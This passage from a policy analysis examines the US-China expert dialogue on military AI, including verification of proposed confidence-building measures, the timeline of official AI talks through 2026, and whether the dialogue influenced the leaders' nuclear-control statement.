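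Both Chinese authors called for "red lines", but they meant different things. Sun meant military uses of AI that the major powers would agree never to adopt. Xiao meant sensitive areas where the two countries would accept that they cannot cooperate, and which they should not keep enlarging. An American official who had read only Sun might therefore think a Chinese colleague was proposing to ban certain weapons when the colleague meant areas closed to cooperation. Sun and Xiao work at the same centre, and neither use of the term appears to be a mistranslation.

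In her closing comment, Sisson accepted that her model covers neither the technical details nor the political setting, which she had left out deliberately. She thought most discussion of military AI was either too technical for policymakers to use or too abstract to be productive, and she wanted a simple structure that would get people to discuss concepts and values instead of exchanging stories about particular events. The model was meant to help well-intentioned people prepare for a time when relations are better, "not to prove or to predict."

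That defence is fair for the four phases, which help to organise a discussion, but weaker for the ranking methods. Governments would use those methods to decide what to work on first, and a method that can put any of three dangers at the top does not help them much.

### What could work without verification

A promise can be useful without inspections if each country has its own reasons to keep it, or if the other would notice a breach. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applied a similar standard to the two governments' plans for an AI incident channel. Because the plans include no enforcement or verification, she evaluated them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

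By that standard, the proposals in the paper vary a good deal:

| Proposal | What the other country could check | Prospects without verification |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that official messages are genuine | Whether each message passes | Good |
| Shared definitions and types of failure | The agreed text | Good, but with modest effects |
| Notice of exercises | Whether a large exercise took place, but not what software it used | Fairly good |
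| Standard procedure for communicating | Whether anyone answers | Good only if officers are free to answer |
| Exchange of testing principles | The documents, but not whether anyone follows them | Limited |
| Human authorisation of weapons in encounters | Almost nothing | Limited |
| No AI interference with nuclear command | Sometimes an intrusion, but rarely whether it involved AI | Poor |

Tests for official messages are the easiest case. If the two governments agree on a code that only a genuine caller would know, each can check a message without knowing anything about the other's software. A government that broke its promise and sent a deepfake would gain little, because the fake would fail the test.

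The communication procedure has an encouraging precedent in the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which Dong Ting describes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. The two governments agreed to set it up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which one important message had taken almost twelve hours to receive and decode. They used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. It settled none of their basic disputes, but Dong credits it with giving leaders a few hours to think.

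In September 2026, Brookings published a follow-up by Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who has also taken part in the dialogue. Jiang proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The same article cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins, who doubts the value of the existing military line. Chinese officials refused American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023, and she wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days.

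In the hypothetical incident, Washington might order its cyberattack within hours. The hotline would therefore work much better if Beijing authorised its duty officers in advance to pass on a few facts, such as the short list Qi Haotian proposed, without waiting for the leadership. It is doubtful that the Chinese system would allow this.

The promise that a person will authorise any use of weapons is harder to judge. A pilot cannot see whether a person or a machine is controlling a drone flying alongside. But each government has a strong reason to keep the promise, since neither wants its drones to start a war by mistake. The promise could also make a malfunction look like a deliberate attack, because the other side might assume that a person had authorised it. The two governments should therefore adopt the promise together with the communication procedure.

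Kahl's promise about nuclear command covers the greatest danger and is the hardest to check. AsiaOne reports that in the follow-up, Sisson proposed a narrower rule, under which only people would have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. That rule alone would still let a general order such an attack on nuclear command, which Kahl's promise would forbid.

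A country that found an intruder in its nuclear command network could rarely tell whether the intruder had used AI or whether a person had given the order. A promise not to interfere with such networks by any means would be easier to verify, because the country would only have to find the intrusion. But it would restrict both militaries more, and they may want to keep the option of such attacks for a war. They would also have to decide whether the promise covered spying, since an intruder only collecting information can look much like one preparing an attack.

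## What the dialogue offers the two governments

The two teams can give officials in Washington and Beijing ideas they have had no time to develop themselves, and some warning of how the other country might react. Both governments could use the help. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but they have not said publicly what counts as one. Showing that either government has acted on the teams' ideas is much harder.

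### How an idea could reach an official

Edelman's point that officials cannot spend a hundred hours on one question explains why they might want outside help, but not how that help would reach them. In the Brookings podcast, he compared Track II talks to a UN group on cybersecurity that he was involved in for years. The experts in that group tried to anticipate where policy was heading and reach some common understandings, and governments could then take up parts of the work or none of it. The comparison is a little generous to Track II, because governments nominate the members of such UN groups and at least expect a report from them.

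The most direct way for the dialogue to inform a government is through a briefing. Xiao Qian and Zhu Rongsheng mentioned reports to government departments, which would count as briefings, but they named no department and gave no dates.

The dialogue's ideas could also reach government through participants who have worked there, such as Kahl, Hass and Edelman, who know how a proposal gets into a president's briefing papers. But the best-documented moves have been from government into the dialogue, which brings official thinking to the teams. To bring ideas into government, a participant would have to take a government post or talk to former colleagues who still have one. Both are plausible, but neither host has described a case.

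Officials can also read what the teams publish or follow their public events. In October 2026, for example, Brookings held a discussion on practical ways forward for the official AI talks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This route is the easiest and leaves the least trace, because officials who borrow an idea from a website need not tell anyone.

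Edelman values the deniability that the dialogue gives the two governments. For example, the teams might propose letting duty officers share a few facts about an AI accident without waiting for their leaders. A Pentagon official could ask the American participants how the Chinese team had reacted. If a professor from a PLA university had objected to one line, the official could drop it before proposing anything to Beijing. If the idea leaked and angered Congress, the official could truthfully say that it was not the government's. The drawback is that, because both governments can disown the teams' ideas, neither has to adopt them.

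### The official talks so far

Officials of the two countries have met about AI only a few times, and the leaders have made most of the announcements.

| Date | Place | What the two governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | California | Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials met about AI for the first time |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
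| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Officials discussed AI alongside trade |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, according to the US treasury secretary |

The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement or project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes two delegations with different aims. The Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, and Beijing seemed to want the talks mainly to steady the overall relationship. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. The Americans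 complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about export controls.

Trump showed little enthusiasm for the talks he agreed to in May 2026. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails on AI, but that it was hard to propose them to a country the United States was competing with. Specialists DigiChina's *Forum* consulted after the visit were also unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

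China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue under their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry was almost certainly referring to the New York meeting four days earlier between Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, reported in The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Geneva is no longer the only official meeting on AI, but the next one came 28 months later and also covered tariffs.

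Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two leaders agreed to continue the talks and create the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese State Council called it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the new term.

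The difference may be harmless, since Trump uses the new term for AI in general. But an American duty officer could reasonably take "SI incident" to mean trouble with one of the most advanced models, while a Chinese officer would also report a simple targeting program that had misread a radar signal. The two teams had this kind of problem with their glossaries.

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would take place in November. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not announced a date a week later. It is unclear whether the round took place.

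Trump and Xi did meet that month, in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in the same interview he described the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should start without a person involved.

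The first promise would apparently require somebody to take part in each choice of target, which is close to the Chinese team's definition of meaningful human control. The second would allow a general to order an attack and then let drones choose every target. As Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

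### Whether the teams influenced the nuclear statement

The Lima statement is the main evidence that the dialogue has influenced the two governments. At the January 2025 Brookings webinar, Kahl said that the teams had come to agree during the dialogue on human control of nuclear launch decisions, and that they were proud the two presidents had endorsed it. He did not say that the teams' agreement had led to the presidents' endorsement. Forrest went further and said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

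The dates fit poorly with Forrest's account. Hass and Kahl described the teams' nuclear understanding in their Brookings article of April 2024, four months before either team published a glossary. The glossaries have no entry for a nuclear launch decision, and they could have helped only in the eleven weeks between their publication and the Lima meeting.

Kahl's version fits the dates better, because the teams had announced their agreement about seven months before Lima. But the American government had adopted the principle before that. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review repeated the commitment that October. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to make the same commitment.

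Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official when it published that review. Allen's 2020 list of the teams' agreements does not include the nuclear principle, so the American team may well have brought it to the dialogue from the government, perhaps from Kahl.

It also means Washington did not need persuading by 2024. If the dialogue made a difference, it probably did so in Beijing, where outsiders are least able to confirm it. The two governments also had six months between Geneva and Lima to negotiate the statement directly.

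The presidents' wording shows no sign of being borrowed from the teams. The teams said that humans must control, and be responsible for, the "final decision" to use nuclear weapons. The presidents affirmed human control over "decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons", which could include earlier decisions, and did not mention responsibility. The case for influence would be much stronger if the presidents had used an unusual phrase from the teams.

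A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little it proves that the teams agreed first. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the dialogue helped to persuade Beijing. If it did, the teams must have agreed before the presidents. But they would probably have agreed first anyway, say with a probability of 80 per cent, because a few dozen experts can endorse a popular principle much faster than two governments can. The chance that the dialogue helped is then

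0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24.

Learning who agreed first therefore raises the estimate only from 20 to 24 per cent. A Chinese official's memoir recalling that a briefing from CISS had changed the ministry's position would be far better evidence. If the chance of such a memoir is 5 per cent when the dialogue helped and 0.1 per cent when it did not, finding one would raise the original estimate from 20 to about 93 per cent. An internal paper that cited the teams' work would be similarly convincing. Neither has appeared, but Chinese officials rarely publish such things, so their absence is only weak evidence that the dialogue did not help.

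The same question applies to the incident channel. On 3 September 2026 Xiao proposed that agencies in both countries name emergency contact points for AI, and about three weeks later the two governments agreed on their channel. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had worked on the channel in the meetings before the summit. The idea of a hotline also dates back to the Cold War. Xiao had complained that Beijing was letting the United States shape much of the agenda.

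The dialogue more plausibly had a modest effect. Chinese experts who advise their government had discussed AI and nuclear weapons with Americans for years, so when Washington asked for a statement, the idea was already familiar to some of the people Beijing might have consulted. That could have removed an objection or two, though this would be almost impossible to prove.

### The case against the dialogue

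Hass said in the podcast that he had heard scepticism about Track II talks both in government and since leaving. Detailed criticism of this dialogue is hard to find, perhaps because outsiders see so little of it, but the general case against such talks is fairly strong.

The dialogue has produced nothing binding in seven years. Even the Lima statement, its leading example of success, is a political promise that neither country can verify. There is no visible sign that the dialogue has changed the PLA's policy, and after fourteen rounds China still has not published its rules for military AI.

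A sceptic could also cite Xiao, who wrote in September 2026 that experts were already discussing many of the technical issues in Track II talks and elsewhere, and that the main obstacles were political. If she is right, more expert discussion may not help much, because experts cannot lift sanctions or make the two presidents trust each other. Trump's doubts about agreeing guardrails with a competitor are one such political obstacle.

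The dialogue also risks becoming talk for its own sake. Edelman said that nobody wants this, but when the main aim is to learn how the other side makes decisions, it is hard to detect. Participants can always say they have learned something, and outsiders cannot check whether they have.

Besides the risk of disclosure that Guest and Williams warned about, taking part may harm the participants themselves. Xiao wrote that researchers need to be able to join such discussions without worrying that it will make their future travel or academic exchanges more difficult. Those who do worry may stay away, or attend but say little.

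### Replies to the critics

Edelman replies that a Track II dialogue should not claim to have more access than official talks, and that it is useful if it gives officials better ideas than they would otherwise have. On this view, looking for binding results is a mistake because the participants have no power to produce them. That is fair, but supporters who accept it should also be careful about taking credit for what presidents sign.

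The dialogue's low cost is another argument for it. A private donor pays much of the bill, and even a tiny reduction in the chance of a war between two nuclear powers would be worth far more than the cost of travel and hotels. But the same argument would justify almost any meeting between Americans and Chinese, even a useless one, so it supports continuing the dialogue without showing that it works.

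Hass wanted diplomats to agree on the agenda and the expected results before the next official talks. He called the 2024 meeting in Geneva "shambolic" and said the diplomats had not prepared properly, so the two sides arrived with different expectations about both. Geopolitechs describes the meeting more kindly, saying that the tone was positive and that the meeting was never likely to produce much. But it also describes two delegations with different purposes, which supports Hass's diagnosis.

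The dialogue's participants have spent years learning what the other side means, so they should be able to help the two governments avoid the bad preparation that can ruin official talks. But officials arrived at their 2024 meeting with different agendas, even though the teams had met nine times by then and Hass and Kahl had published a list of suggested topics only weeks before. The list included attacks by AI-enabled systems on hospitals, dams and power grids, the release of dangerous pathogens, and the labelling of AI-generated videos.

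Hass did not explain why the teams' work made so little difference. The officials may not have read it, or they may have read it and had other priorities, since the Chinese delegation was bound to raise export controls whatever any expert recommended. Briefing the officials who will attend the talks, in both capitals, before they settle the agenda would be a fairly simple way to make sure they know the work, but a Track II dialogue cannot change their priorities.

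### What officials could use now

The incident channel is probably the best opportunity the teams have had to be useful. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. The governments also have not said who will staff the channel.

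The teams already have material on most of these questions, including Kahl's proposed classification of failures, Qi Haotian's short list of facts to exchange and the two definitions of "loss of control". They could combine this material into a one-page form and test it in one of Schneider's games. If the players were evenly split on whether an accident called for a warning, the officials would know which part of the form to rewrite.

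Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the governments start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder this. Xiao's contact points are a similarly small first step. She also described an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety specialists know the most about advanced AI but only governments can make policy or manage a crisis. A Track II dialogue is a natural way to connect these experts with governments, although this one has had very few participants from companies.

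The teams may have trouble getting their ideas to the right people. Treasury and trade officials have led much of the work on AI in 2026, while most of the American team's experience is in defence and diplomacy. The two governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. Those talks may be a better place for the teams' ideas, because the officials involved will already know why a misread radar signal is dangerous.

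### The joint appearance in Geneva

In the summer of 2026 Xiao and Edelman took the dialogue to a wider audience when they spoke together in Geneva at the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, which UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, organised. Edelman said in the podcast that he wanted the audience to understand that AI was moving faster than governments, and that people needed to discuss it both between the United States and China and more widely.

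Many people at the conference were anxious about where the US–China relationship was heading and wanted any bilateral talks to be part of a global discussion. Edelman said that countries with fewer resources feel they are given rules for AI that they don't help write. Some participants wanted a single international body for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose head addressed the conference.

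Edelman was doubtful about a single body because he thought international organisations might find it even harder than governments to keep up with the technology. He expected talks between Washington and Beijing to stay at the forefront because they have the most to gain and lose. This is close to Chris Meserole's original hope that the two powers would agree on norms first and others would follow. But the nuclear principle, the best example so far, did not spread that way, since Britain and France accepted it two years before China.

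Public appearances let other governments hear about the teams' work and question it, which they could not do when the talks were confidential. They may also make some ideas harder for Washington and Beijing to use, because officials can quietly try out a proposal that isn't public, but once two experts have presented it at a UN event, both governments may have to say whether they support it. The teams will probably want to keep their less finished ideas for the closed meetings.
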